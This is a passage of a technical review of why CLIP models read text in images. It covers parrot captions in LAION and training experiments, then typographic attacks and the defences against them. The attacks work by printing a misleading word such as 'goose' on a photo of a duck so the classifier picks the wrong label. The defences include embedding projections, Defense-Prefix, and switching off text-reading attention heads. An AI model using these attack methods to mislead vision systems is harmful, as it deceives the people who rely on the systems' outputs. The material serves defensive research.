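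Goh and colleagues found signs that CLIP responds to the meaning of words in images as well as their spelling. They recorded the activations for a picture of each word and subtracted the average over many words, which removes whatever all pictures of black text on white have in common. They then treated the results as word embeddings. The nearest neighbours of "Xbox" included the related words "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Console", but also the similarly spelled "Box" and "Lightbox". Those of "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". In an embedding learned from ordinary text, the neighbours of "France" were Austria, Belgium and Germany.

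Arithmetic with these vectors sometimes worked too. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" could give "queen", but only after the researchers masked neurons that respond to spelling, such as the one for "-ing". They don't report how often this works.

Despite its English training data, CLIP also reads a few words in other languages. A "positivity" neuron responds to pictures of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", and to the Indonesian "Selamat". As noted in the section on region neurons, this doesn't extend to non-Latin scripts. Goh and colleagues wondered whether more text in the Latin alphabet had passed OpenAI's language filter, or whether a new language is easier to learn once a model has learned the alphabet. The captions may also help explain the difference. People writing in English can easily copy "Merci" from a greeting card into a caption, but they usually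 translate or ignore a Japanese sign.

### Captions that repeat the words in the picture

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-recognition program on 1.99 billion images from LAION-2B. It found text in 54.6% of them. In 61% of those images, or a third of the whole collection, the caption contained at least one of the pictured words. Lin and colleagues call these "parrot captions". (The introduction to their paper gives a share of over 90%, which their own counts don't support.)

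They also calculated what share of each caption's words appears in the picture. If a bottle's label reads "vintage" and the caption is "vintage wine", the share is one half. The average was 15.4% over all images and 28.2% over images with text. Allowing for small spelling differences roughly doubled both figures. All these figures are approximate because the program misses or misspells some words, which lowers the exact-match figures, and the matching procedure doesn't exclude words like "the" and "of", which raises them.

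A much smaller study sorted the pairs by hand. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, examined 500 pairs from LAION and judged what in each image matched the caption:

| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture, with no text present | 46.7% |
| The picture, with unrelated text present | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and its text | 19.1% |
| Only the text | 20.7% |
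| Nothing | 3.7% |

Book covers are typical of the pairs where the caption matches only the text in the image. A training batch of 32,768 pairs may include hundreds of books, and "a book" describes them all equally well. The title distinguishes each book from the rest, so a model that can match even part of the title's spelling to the caption will have a lower loss. Over millions of such pairs, training should produce features for letters and words, even though reading is not an explicit training objective.

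To test how much CLIP relies on the repeated words, Lin and colleagues erased them and filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels. They then used OpenAI's ViT-B/32 to measure the CLIP score, the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings. The mean score for images with text fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When they instead erased areas taken from the text positions of other images, it fell only to 0.334, so damage to the picture explains little of the drop.

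LAION-2B leaves out image-text pairs that scored below 0.28 with an OpenAI model. Erasing the repeated words lowered the average score by 0.037, about two-thirds of its margin above that threshold. But some images scored higher once the text was erased, for example when it was a watermark or the name "EMILY" on a bag.

### Training CLIP on chosen subsets

Counts and erasures show that the captions repeat text in the images and that CLIP uses this text, but they don't show that the captions caused CLIP to use it. Lin and colleagues therefore trained new CLIP models on different subsets of LAION-2B, with the same settings each time. They also trained BLIP, a model that can answer questions about images, on subsets chosen the same way. The table gives results, in percentages, for training on 3 million pairs with a ResNet-50 as CLIP's image encoder.

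| Training pairs | CLIP: ImageNet, zero-shot | CLIP: average of 38 tasks | BLIP: ordinary questions | BLIP: questions that require reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 20.4 | 25.6 | 71.1 | 15.4 |
| No text in the images | 22.8 | 28.2 | 71.2 | 13.7 |
| Text in every image | 7.1 | 16.4 | 68.9 | 19.1 |
| Text, but captions repeat none of it | 19.3 | 24.7 | 71.1 | 14.0 |
| Captions with at least 30% repeated words | 3.1 | 13.7 | 67.4 | 19.3 |
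| Captions with only repeated words | 1.2 | 10.2 | 66.2 | 18.5 |

The models trained only on images containing text were the best at reading words in images. Lin and colleagues measured this by rendering single words as images and comparing them with the same words typed. The same models were much worse at classifying photographs, even with four times as much training data. A ResNet trained on 12 million pairs reached 40.9% accuracy on ImageNet when none of the training images contained text, 36.0% when the pairs were a random sample, and 12.9% when every training image contained text.

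The fourth row is the most informative because the images in that subset all contain text that the captions don't repeat, yet the results are close to those for a random sample. Learning to read therefore depends mostly on whether captions repeat the text in the images. But more repetition didn't always improve reading. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because captions with a high share of repeated words tend to be shorter.

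These subsets also differ in the kinds of images they contain. Images whose captions repeat their text include many posters and book covers, while images whose captions don't probably include more photographs with a watermark or a web address. A model trained on book covers would be bad at recognising dogs even if it never learned to read text.

Maini and colleagues avoided most of this problem by making the images themselves. They started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet photographs and added image-caption pairs of one kind at a time, keeping the number of training steps fixed. They measured the change in accuracy on ten ImageNet classes per million added pairs. Photographs with matching captions gave +0.23. Printing the caption on the photograph gave +0.27, and printing an unrelated caption on it gave +0.24. Printing the caption on an unrelated picture, so that only the printed text matched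 the caption, gave −0.89, about as bad as the −0.80 for photographs with mismatched captions.

Text in a useful photograph therefore did not lower accuracy in this experiment. The pairs that lowered it were those a model could match only by reading. But Maini and colleagues tested accuracy on photographs, and pairs that don't help a model recognise dogs can still help it read signs, as the last column of the table above shows.

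### The effect of filtering with CLIP

LAION's creators selected its image-caption pairs by CLIP score, and CLIP gives high scores to images that contain the words of their captions. Some of the text in LAION-2B's images may therefore be there because OpenAI's model could already recognize written words.

Lin and colleagues checked this with CC12M, a dataset filtered by fixed rules rather than a CLIP model. Text appears in 37.1% of its images, and 6.2% of its caption words also appear in the images, compared with 15.4% in LAION-2B. Text is therefore common in web images even without CLIP filtering, but words shared by image and caption are much less common. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the CLIP filter, because CC12M's own rules also affect which captions remain.

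Six of the ViT-B-16 models tested by Westerhoff and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. All six were trained on CommonPool data, either unfiltered or filtered in different ways. Filtering by CLIP score lowered accuracy on the handwritten notes from 88.7% to 71.2%. LAION's filter, which also uses a CLIP score, lowered it to 79.2%. With the three other filters, accuracy was between 90.1% and 91.8%. Selecting pairs by CLIP score seems to make a model more vulnerable to written words.

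The least useful pairs can also have the highest CLIP scores. In another set of training runs, Lin and colleagues grouped images by how much their score fell when all the text was erased. The group with the largest falls had the highest average score before the erasure, 0.376, but a ResNet trained on it reached only 0.9% accuracy on ImageNet.

Filtering with CLIP can't be the original cause, though, because OpenAI's first CLIP could read, and there was no earlier CLIP model to filter its training data. Models trained on unfiltered data also learn to read. On pictures of single words, the average similarity between the pictured word and the same word typed was 0.338 for a model trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs, 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for a model trained on LAION-2B. These averages are only a rough measure of reading, because they leave out the similarity between each picture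 and the wrong words.

The evidence for this explanation is indirect for OpenAI's own model, because OpenAI has not released the 400 million training pairs and outsiders cannot count how many captions repeat text in the images. The closest evidence comes from *Less is More*, an Apple study by Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2023). It used 1.1 billion pairs, mostly from the web and none from LAION, and found text in about 40% of the images. OpenAI's collection would have to be very unusual to contain little text.

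### Removing text from the training data

Cao and colleagues trained four versions of a ViT-B/16 CLIP for the same number of steps. They trained one on all 1.1 billion image-caption pairs, one on a random 0.7 billion, one on the 0.7 billion with no detected text in the image, and one on all the pairs with the text in the images blurred until a person couldn't read it. To test the models, they added the name of an easily confused class to each ImageNet validation picture, such as "goose" on a picture of a duck.

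| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet with misleading words |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 68.7% | 35.7% |
| Random 0.7 billion | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| Text blurred | 68.3% | 45.8% |
| Images with text removed | 70.8% | 68.8% |

When the model was trained without images that contain text, adding misleading words to pictures lowered its accuracy by only two percentage points, compared with 33 for the model trained on everything. This is some of the strongest evidence that the vulnerability comes from the training data, since the architecture and the amount of training were the same. Excluding these images had a similar effect on a larger model, ViT-L/14, raising its accuracy on the altered pictures from 41.5% to 74.6%.

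Blurring text helped much less than removing whole images, which is surprising. A possible explanation is that text detectors miss some words, and blurring leaves those words next to captions that may repeat them. Removing the whole image also eliminates the missed words, as long as the detector finds any text in it. Cao and colleagues don't test this explanation.

They also acknowledge that their model may have lost the ability to read, and propose leaving reading to separate software. Maini and colleagues developed a less drastic method. Their program covers the text in each image with the average colour around it, recalculates the CLIP score, and drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. The remaining images keep their text for training. Of the 500 pairs sorted by hand, this removed 95 of the 103 where only the text matched the caption. It was far from precise, since it also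 removed 50 of the 96 where both the text and the visual content matched, and 76 of the 234 that had no text.

On a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, the method still raised a ResNet-50's zero-shot ImageNet accuracy from 26.3% to 32.5%. Keeping the half of the pairs with the highest ordinary CLIP scores gave 25.7%, slightly worse than using all of them.

None of these studies examined single neurons. The one trained on images without text would be a good model for this. If a Spider-Man neuron responds to the word "spider" because captions repeat the text in training images, a similar neuron in that model should respond to costumes and comics but hardly at all to the printed word.

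### Labels next to things, and encoders trained without captions

Materzyńska and colleagues proposed a different cause. Text on products, signs and labels often appears next to the things it names, so a network may have trouble separating a tin of peas from the word "peas". On this account, the link between word and object comes from the images, and captions don't need to repeat the visible text.

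The two explanations are compatible. Captions full of names, titles and product codes can explain how CLIP matches a picture of a nonsense string with the same string typed as text, whereas labels next to objects can't, because the string names no object. Such labels could more easily explain why CLIP represents a photograph of a playground and a picture of the word "playground" similarly. But captions could also produce this link, as with the Nike logo and the word "Nike". If a photograph and a poster both have "playground" in their captions, CLIP could learn the link without a picture that shows the word and the place together.

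Encoders trained only on images can help separate the explanations, because they have no captions to learn from. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes Web-DINO, a family of such encoders. One version was trained only on the 1.3% of images that passed the strictest filter for text. It beat a CLIP model of the same size, trained on the full collection with captions, by 4.3 percentage points on questions about text and charts. An encoder can therefore learn to represent text well without captions if enough of its images contain text. However, a language model answers the questions in these tests, so they don't show whether the encoder itself represents what the words mean.

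Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested more directly whether vision models learn what words mean. They rendered 1,481 words and names on 96 background photographs. From the embedding of each image, they subtracted the embedding of the same image with its letters scrambled into a texture. They averaged these differences over the backgrounds for each word, then subtracted the average over the vocabulary. They then checked whether a word's ten nearest neighbours, out of 1,560 candidates, included a particular partner. Ten candidates chosen at random would include it 0.6% of the time. The table shows how often, in percent, each of three kinds of partner appeared.

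| Model | Captions in training | Capital of a country | Synonym | Similarly spelled word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Yes | 55.0 | 20.0 | 85.3 |
| SigLIP2-B | Yes | 18.3 | 6.0 | 94.7 |
| DINOv3-B | No | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.3 |
| DINOv3-L | No | 11.7 | 1.3 | 82.0 |
| DINOv3-H | No | 60.0 | 6.0 | 60.7 |
| DINOv3-7B | No | 60.0 | 10.0 | 62.0 |
| Web-DINO-1B | No | 0.0 | 0.7 | 54.7 |

The two largest DINOv3 models, which trained without captions, matched countries with capitals about as well as CLIP did. An image encoder can therefore learn relations between pictured words without training on captions, though captions may make this easier. DINOv3-B, which is in the same size class as CLIP-B, found none of the capitals or synonyms, but the two models also trained on different images.

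Spelling still influences every model more than meaning does. All the models found words that differ from the query by one letter, such as "torch" for "touch", more often than synonyms. For CLIP-B, the nearest neighbours of "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch", while DINOv3-H put "ferrari" first. SigLIP2-B, a newer model trained with captions, was better than CLIP-B at spelling but worse at capitals and synonyms.

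Gjølbye and colleagues also compared images of class names with photographs of the objects. In the two largest DINOv3 models, the embeddings of words and objects were aligned, even though the researchers had favoured classes whose photographs contained little text. This supports the idea that a model can learn to link a word to a thing from images alone. Labels next to objects are an obvious source for that link, but they can't easily explain how the models link countries to their capitals. The models may have learned this from maps, posters and newspaper pages where "Germany" and "Berlin" appear together.

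In a further experiment, Gjølbye and colleagues trained DINOv3-H to match images with captions, using only images in which they had detected no text. The model still got better at grouping images of written nouns and at retrieving synonyms. Captions can therefore affect how a model represents the meaning of written words in images even when they don't repeat those words, at least if the model can already read. The same training hardly changed the other models they tried.

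## Interventions inside the model: separating written from visual concepts

If CLIP learned to read from captions that repeat the text in images, it may be possible to remove reading from a trained model and keep object recognition. Researchers have tried this at the output embedding, in the weights, in the captions and inside the transformer. The results also bear on multimodal neurons. If CLIP handles words and objects in separate parts, researchers can switch off the part that reads, but silencing a neuron that responds to both would also affect object recognition.

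### Projecting the embedding

Materzyńska and colleagues left both encoders of ViT-B/32 unchanged and trained a matrix W that turns each 512-number embedding into a shorter one. Each training example had five parts: an ImageNet photograph, its class name as text, a picture of a random word, that word as text, and the photograph with the word printed on it. Half of the words were nonsense strings.

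They trained one projection to spell and another to forget spelling. The table shows which embeddings each one should move together or apart.

| Pair | Learn to spell | Forget to spell |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a word and the same word typed | Together | Apart |
| Photograph with a printed word and a picture of that word | Together | Apart |
| Photograph with a printed word and that word typed | Together | Apart |
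| Photograph and its class name | Apart | Together |
| Photograph with a printed word and its class name | Apart | Together |
| Photograph with and without the printed word | Apart | Together |

The final versions each use four of these six terms, plus a penalty, ‖I − WWᵀ‖, that keeps W close to orthogonal. With this penalty, training can select which directions of the embedding to keep but can't stretch some and shrink others. The forgetting projection reached 50.4% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs with the penalty, but only 12.9% without it.

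To find how many dimensions are needed to represent spelling, Materzyńska and colleagues projected CLIP's embedding to sizes from 32 to 512 dimensions, in steps of 32, and tested each on nonsense strings. The best size was 64. At 512, an orthogonal matrix only rotates the embedding, so the cosine similarities don't change. A smaller embedding can leave out directions that describe objects, which only add noise when matching letters.

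With a 64-dimensional projection, the image encoder picked the right typed string for 88.2% of the nonsense strings, up from 61.9%. Its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell to 0.19%, close to chance. The projection also worked on photographs of real words, where it picked the right word from 1,000 candidates 64.6% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the full embedding. An eighth of the dimensions therefore holds most of the information needed for CLIP to match a word by its spelling.

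The forgetting projection keeps 256 numbers. It raised accuracy on photographs with added text from 33.0% to 40.6%, but lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 56.7% to 50.4%. Added text lowered accuracy by 23.7 points before the projection and by 9.8 points after it, but nearly half of this improvement comes from the lower score on clean photographs. The projection also removed almost all of CLIP's ability to match pictured English words with the same words typed, which fell from 76.3% to 1.4%.

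Materzyńska and colleagues then tested the projection on their 180 photographs of objects with handwritten labels. Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 77.2%, even though the training examples had only computer-printed words. The gain may be larger than on ImageNet because the photographs show only 20 kinds of object, so the loss of finer visual detail matters less.

A made-up example with three axes shows what such a projection can remove. The axes represent looking like an apple, looking like an iPod, and the spelling "iPod". The caption "apple" is (1, 0, 0) and the caption "iPod" is (0, 0.6, 0.8). An image of an apple with an "iPod" label is (0.6, 0, 0.8), so its similarity is 0.60 to "apple" and 0.64 to "iPod". Removing the spelling axis changes these similarities to 1 and 0, so the closest caption changes from "iPod" to "apple".

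Suppose a multimodal neuron responds to the written word as it would to a real iPod, which moves the image to (0.5, 0.6, 0.6). Removing the spelling axis leaves similarities of 0.64 to "apple" and 0.77 to "iPod", so the attack still works. The projection could remove the iPod axis too, but then CLIP would be worse at recognising real iPods. Removing axes like this one may explain some of the lost accuracy on clean photographs, though halving the length of the embedding could also lower accuracy.

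### Changing the weights or the captions

PAINT, an early method, changes the whole image encoder. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, first trained CLIP further on a task it did badly, then mixed the old and new weights:

θ_patched = (1 − α) θ_old + α θ_new

With α = 0.35, a weight that training changed from 0.20 to 0.40 ends up at 0.27. The mixture keeps much of the new skill while staying close to the original model. On nine tasks, PAINT raised accuracy by 15 to 60 percentage points and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. Because the method can change every weight in the encoder, its success is little help in locating the parts of CLIP that read text.

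Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed only the captions. They put an artificial word, [DP], before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog", and trained the vector that represents it. The loss rewards correct answers on photographs with misleading words and, with three times the weight, penalises any change in CLIP's answers on clean photographs.

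Azuma and Matsui compared three defences on ViT-B/32. The table gives average accuracy in percent on ten ordinary datasets, on the same datasets with misleading words printed on the images, and on three sets of photographs of objects with physical labels attached.

| Defence | Ordinary images | Printed words | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 34.6 | 46.8 |
| Forgetting projection | 49.5 | 37.4 | 63.6 |
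| PAINT | 59.6 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9 | 44.2 | 64.5 |

The projection lowers the score on ordinary images by about 12 points here, roughly twice the drop on ImageNet. PAINT does best on printed words like those it was trained on, but worst on real labels.

Defense-Prefix is now mainly of historical interest as a defence, but it shows that the image embedding of a labelled object contains information about the object that classification with ordinary captions misses. The embedding is the same with and without the prefix, so the better answers with the prefix must come from information already in the embedding.

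### Switching off sparse features

Later methods intervene inside the vision transformer, which represents each image patch as a vector called a token. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and its final state becomes the image embedding.

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), Joseph, Suresh and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders with 49,152 features each on the layers of ViT-B/32. To find features that respond to text in images, they compared ImageNet photographs with copies that had a misleading word printed on them. They selected each feature whose average activation was at least 1 higher on the copies, then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with a selected one.

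This gave 495 features, about 1% of the total. Joseph and colleagues set them to zero in the last layer. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points, while accuracy on the three common sets of labelled photographs rose:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | Materzyńska photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 54% |
| Defense-Prefix | 73% | 66% | 83% |
| Sparse features off | 72% | 67% | 79% |
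| Both | 73% | 67% | 88% |

On its own, Joseph and colleagues' method beat Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT photographs, although they claim state-of-the-art performance. Its lead there was one point, or about one photograph out of 110. The two methods are easy to combine, since Defense-Prefix changes the captions and theirs changes the image encoder, but combining them clearly helped on only one of the three datasets.

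The selection rule finds features that are more active when an image contains added text. Such a feature might respond to the meaning of a word, to particular letters, or just to the high contrast of print. Removing certain directions from CLIP's last layer weakens the attack with little loss in object recognition, but we can't tell from this result which of these things the features represent.

Another of their experiments compared sparse features with the network's own units in classifying celebrity faces by gender without relying on blonde hair. Suppressing features for blondeness in a single layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 77.8% to as much as 81.1%. The same procedure with the network's own units raised it to 78.9% at most. The images that most activated the selected units showed that these units also responded to things unrelated to blondeness, which makes them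 poor targets for removing a single attribute.

### Dyslexify: removing the heads that attend to text

Hufe and colleagues looked for the model components that carry information about text in an image into the class token. Using linear probes on the class token, they could identify the printed word with over 99% accuracy at the final layer of every model they tested. Attention layers generally raised the probes' accuracy, and the layers between them tended to lower it, so the researchers' method, Dyslexify, searches only among attention heads.

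To score the heads, they printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little writing. A head's score is based on the fraction of its attention from the class token to the image patches that falls on patches with text. For example, if a head gives 0.6 of its attention to image patches, including 0.3 to those with text, it scores 0.5 for that image. The score ignores the rest of the attention, which goes from the class token to itself.

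Dyslexify then goes through the heads from the highest score down. It tests the effect of switching off each head along with those it has already chosen, and skips the head if accuracy on attacked images doesn't improve. It stops when accuracy on clean images would fall a full percentage point below the original, or after ten skipped heads in a row. Switching off a head means setting its contribution to the class token to zero while leaving its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged.

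Hufe and colleagues applied this to five OpenCLIP transformers. The table shows percent accuracy on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, with misleading words printed on the images. In the "Text blurred" comparison, a text detector finds the words and a program blurs them before the original model is given the image. The last two columns show how often each model matched a picture of a word to the right word from a short list.

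| Model | Heads off | Original | Heads off: accuracy | Text blurred | Reading: original | Reading: heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

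On clean images from the same classes, accuracy never fell by more than 0.7 points. The blurred images give a rough estimate of how much accuracy can be recovered, since the printed words cover part of the picture. Dyslexify recovers about two-thirds of that amount in ViT-G and between 82% and 92% in the other models. A small share of the heads therefore accounts for most of the accuracy lost to printed words in these models.

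Shifting these heads' attention away from the patches weakens the attacks (see the section on attack experiments). Hufe and colleagues also shifted attention towards the patches, and the attacks became stronger. Because the effect runs in both directions, general damage to the model is unlikely to explain why the attacks weaken.

The head with the highest text score in ViT-B is head 5 in layer 6. Its attention to the patches was higher when an image contained added text. Some unaltered photographs also produced high values, and many of these contained watermarks or copyright tags. The head therefore seems to respond to text in general, not specifically to the printed attacks.

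### Finding the reading heads without labels

Dyslexify needs labelled images to measure accuracy each time it considers a head. In *Label-Free Localization*, Liu and colleagues instead trained sparse networks on each head's output and used the networks' units to choose heads. They searched only the last 20% of the transformer's layers.

Liu and colleagues selected heads with two rules, based on the measures from the section on brand neurons. The first rule averages image similarity, which they call the Clarity Score, over each head's units and selects heads more than one standard deviation below the average for their layer. This needs only unlabelled photographs. The second rule selects heads with unusually high text attribution scores, but its threshold comes from a small set of artificial attacks.

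In the selected heads, the intervention directs all of the class token's attention to itself, which cuts off every image patch, including those that show the object. The table gives average accuracy in percent for the same five LAION-2B models as in the attack experiments. "Edited images" are pictures with text inserted by an image-editing model.

| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs | Edited images |
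|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 55.1 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 70.9 | 71.4 |
| Clarity Score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 75.3 |
| Text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 71.6 | 76.7 |

The reported improvement of up to 46.9 points is for one model, ViT-H/14, on the Materzyńska photographs. The stated loss of up to 1% on clean images is an average over the five models; with the Clarity Score rule, ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points. The Dyslexify row is Liu and colleagues' own replication. Hufe and colleagues' published results average higher, at 68.5%, 70.7% and 72.2% on the three sets of photographs, so the advantage over Dyslexify is clear only on the Materzyńska photographs.

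In a more convincing test, Liu and colleagues compared the heads chosen by the Clarity Score with 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the chosen set, for each model. Switching off the chosen heads raised accuracy on attacked images by 12.8 to 23.3 points, depending on the model, while switching off random sets changed it by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points. The random sets also lowered accuracy on clean images more, by an average of 3.9 to 11.6 points. In ViT-bigG/14, however, the best random set came within 0.2 points of the chosen set on attacked images.

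Another version of the method switches off a selected head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free photographs. With the Clarity Score rule, this reduced the average loss on clean images from 1.0 to 0.2 points, but accuracy on the Materzyńska photographs fell from 82.4% to 76.8%, which was still well above the other defences.

#### What the heads respond to

The heads that Liu and colleagues call "lexical" respond to the look of writing, whether or not it is readable. When the researchers repeated their text-attribution scoring with scrambled letter shapes in place of real words, the ranking of the heads hardly changed in ViT-B/16 (a correlation of 0.98) and stayed similar in ViT-H/14 (0.79).

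In ViT-B/16, ranking the heads using a blank border instead of text predicted the effect of switching off each head almost as well as using real words. Some heads in this model may therefore be attending to the edges of an image. In ViT-H/14, borders and other shapes without text predicted the effect much less well, so there is stronger evidence that some of its heads specialise in writing.

These tests concern how to find the heads, and they don't rule out that the same heads also transmit what a word says. The transmitted information must at least distinguish between words, because CLIP usually chooses the one written in the image.

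### What this says about multimodal neurons

The head studies support a partial separation between reading and seeing in vision transformers. Switching off at most a few dozen heads removes much of the influence of text and leaves object recognition nearly intact. But the models can still read many words with those heads switched off, and the remaining heads may carry both textual and visual information.

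The heads all add their outputs to the class token, so the class token is one place where information about words and objects is combined. If a reading head's output for the word "iPod" already points towards the embedding of the caption "iPod", adding that output to the class token is enough to raise the caption's score. The image embedding would then be multimodal even if every unit inside the network responded only to words or only to objects.

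The written word and the pictured object could also be combined earlier in the network. Head 5 in layer 6 of ViT-B is about halfway through, so units in several later layers could combine them. Patches can also exchange information before any of it reaches the class token. Neither study looked for such units. One could look for them, switch off the text-reading heads, and check whether the units still respond to pictures of the object but no longer to the word.

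The heads Liu and colleagues chose are all in the last layers, where little processing remains. Their good results suggest that much of the harmful information about text reaches the class token late. This supports the simpler explanation, that the contributions are merely added up, for at least part of the effect.

#### The ResNet models

None of this carries over directly to RN50x4, where Goh and colleagues found unit 244 and the finance neuron. Its only attention heads are in the pooling layer, after the neurons. The convolutional layers have already combined words and objects by that point, so switching off a head can't stop unit 244 from responding to both Spider-Man and the word "spider".

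The heads could still treat a written word and a pictured object differently, because a neuron's activation map keeps their positions separate. Bu and Gandelsman split the output of RN50x16 into contributions from every pair of neuron and head. For example, neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its contribution through head 21 is largest for butterflies on clothing. The images with the largest contributions from a pair generally resembled those for its neuron, not those for its head.

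When Bu and Gandelsman kept the most important 20% of these pairs and replaced the rest with their average contributions, ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 5%. They didn't test typographic attacks. Replacing neuron 1330's contributions in the same way, one head at a time, could make the test of that neuron proposed earlier more precise.

Defense-Prefix works with RN50x4. Azuma and Matsui used the prefix in a system that locates objects in images, where it raised a standard accuracy score by 16.0 points on attacked images and left the score almost unchanged on ordinary ones. The prefix affects only the text encoder, so accuracy improved even though the image encoder's neurons, including the multimodal ones, respond to the misleading word as before.

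### The cost of a model that cannot read

Whether it is worth removing a model's ability to read text in images depends on the use. Hufe and colleagues tested a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, where writing in the image should not influence the answer. On one set of melanoma images, adding misleading words lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the reading heads switched off, accuracy was 81.4% on the images with misleading words and rose slightly to 84.4% on the originals.

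Dyslexify lowered accuracy on pictures of words by 12 to 31 points in the table above, a serious loss for a system that has to read signs or product labels. Hufe and colleagues advise against using their models for tasks that need text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method should cause a similar loss, but they didn't measure it. Their version that switches heads off only when needed doesn't avoid the problem, because a real shop sign could trigger it, as a misleading sticker does.

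Blurring the text is simpler than Dyslexify and gave higher accuracy on attacked images in all five models. Hufe and colleagues point out that blurring requires running a text detector on every image, while Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no further computation. Many users may find the extra computation acceptable, especially as they can turn the blurring off when they need the model to read text. Dyslexify's main advantage is that it helps explain how the attack works.

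Neither defence of the class token protects systems such as LLaVA that use the patch tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore set the selected heads' outputs to zero for all tokens in the image encoders of larger vision-language models. Scores under attack rose by at most 2.4 points for Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL and hardly changed for InternVL3.5. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off random heads worked about as well as switching off the selected ones on two of the three sets of attacked questions.

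The projections leave the encoder intact, so a program could compute the embedding once, then use the 64-number version to read text and the 256-number version to recognise objects. It would still lose accuracy on ordinary photographs, and it would need to be told in advance whether a question is about the writing or the object it is written on.

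## Measurements of how far one neuron carries one concept

Unit 244 and the Trump neuron are hand-picked examples, so they don't show how common such neurons are. A neuron is called monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones, as does the neuron for waste containers that also fires for necklaces. Researchers have tried to measure how common each kind is, first by eye and later with automatic scores, which often disagree because they measure different things.

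### A sample of 50 neurons

Goh and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 38 (76%) interpretable and 9 (18%) polysemantic, with facets that each made sense. They could not interpret the other 3 (6%). Their 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is 64% to 88%, which would be about 1,600 to 2,300 of the 2,560 neurons in RN50x4.

This interval matches the usual formula for a share p in a random sample of size n:

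p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.76 and n = 50, the formula gives 0.76 ± 0.12. It accounts for chance in the sampling of neurons but assumes that every judgement is correct. Goh and colleagues don't report a second rater or a written rule for what counts as interpretable. If a stricter rater had called ten of the 38 neurons polysemantic, the share would be 56%, well below the interval's lower limit of 64%.

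The preliminary analysis relied on each neuron's feature visualizations, most activating images, and top English words, all of which show only its strongest responses. The Africa neuron would pass such a check because of its flags and country names, although its medium activations mostly relate to ethnicity. I therefore take the 76% to mean that a person could sum up most neurons' strongest responses in a phrase.

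Goh and colleagues also had the impression that single neurons are easier to interpret than random directions. They could have tested this by mixing 50 random directions in with the neurons and rating them all without knowing which was which. People are good at finding a common theme in almost any set of pictures, so the 76% would mean more alongside a figure for random directions.

### Conjoined neurons

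A neuron that seems polysemantic may be detecting something its images share. Goh and colleagues concluded that one unit in Inception v1 does respond to two separate things, cars and the heads of cats, rather than to a shared feature such as a likeness between headlights and cats' eyes. Feature visualization of the unit produced a complete cat's head, including whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car.

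In CLIP, the concepts that share a neuron often have a suspicious link. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Another combines Christmas with "ass", and a third combines actors with velociraptors. The words are spelled alike, but the neurons also respond to other facets of each concept. Goh and colleagues call such neurons "conjoined" and suggest several explanations:

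- The overlap is left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the written words apart.
- The model still confuses the words in some cases, for example in very large type.
- Sharing a neuron saves space. This is related to the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting concepts overlap.
- The overlap is a coincidence. Each concept has many facets, so some of the concepts that share a neuron will resemble each other by chance.

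Tests by Gjølbye and colleagues give the second explanation some support, since a fully trained CLIP model still placed similarly spelled words close together. But the three striking examples could still be a coincidence. Ruling that out would require listing the concepts in many polysemantic neurons and checking whether concepts that share a neuron are spelled more alike than concepts paired at random.

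### Three neurons per ImageNet class

The sparse probe described in the first section reached a top-five accuracy of 56.4%, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. It uses about three neurons for each of 1,000 classes, so it has only about 3,000 weights, few enough for Goh and colleagues to inspect.

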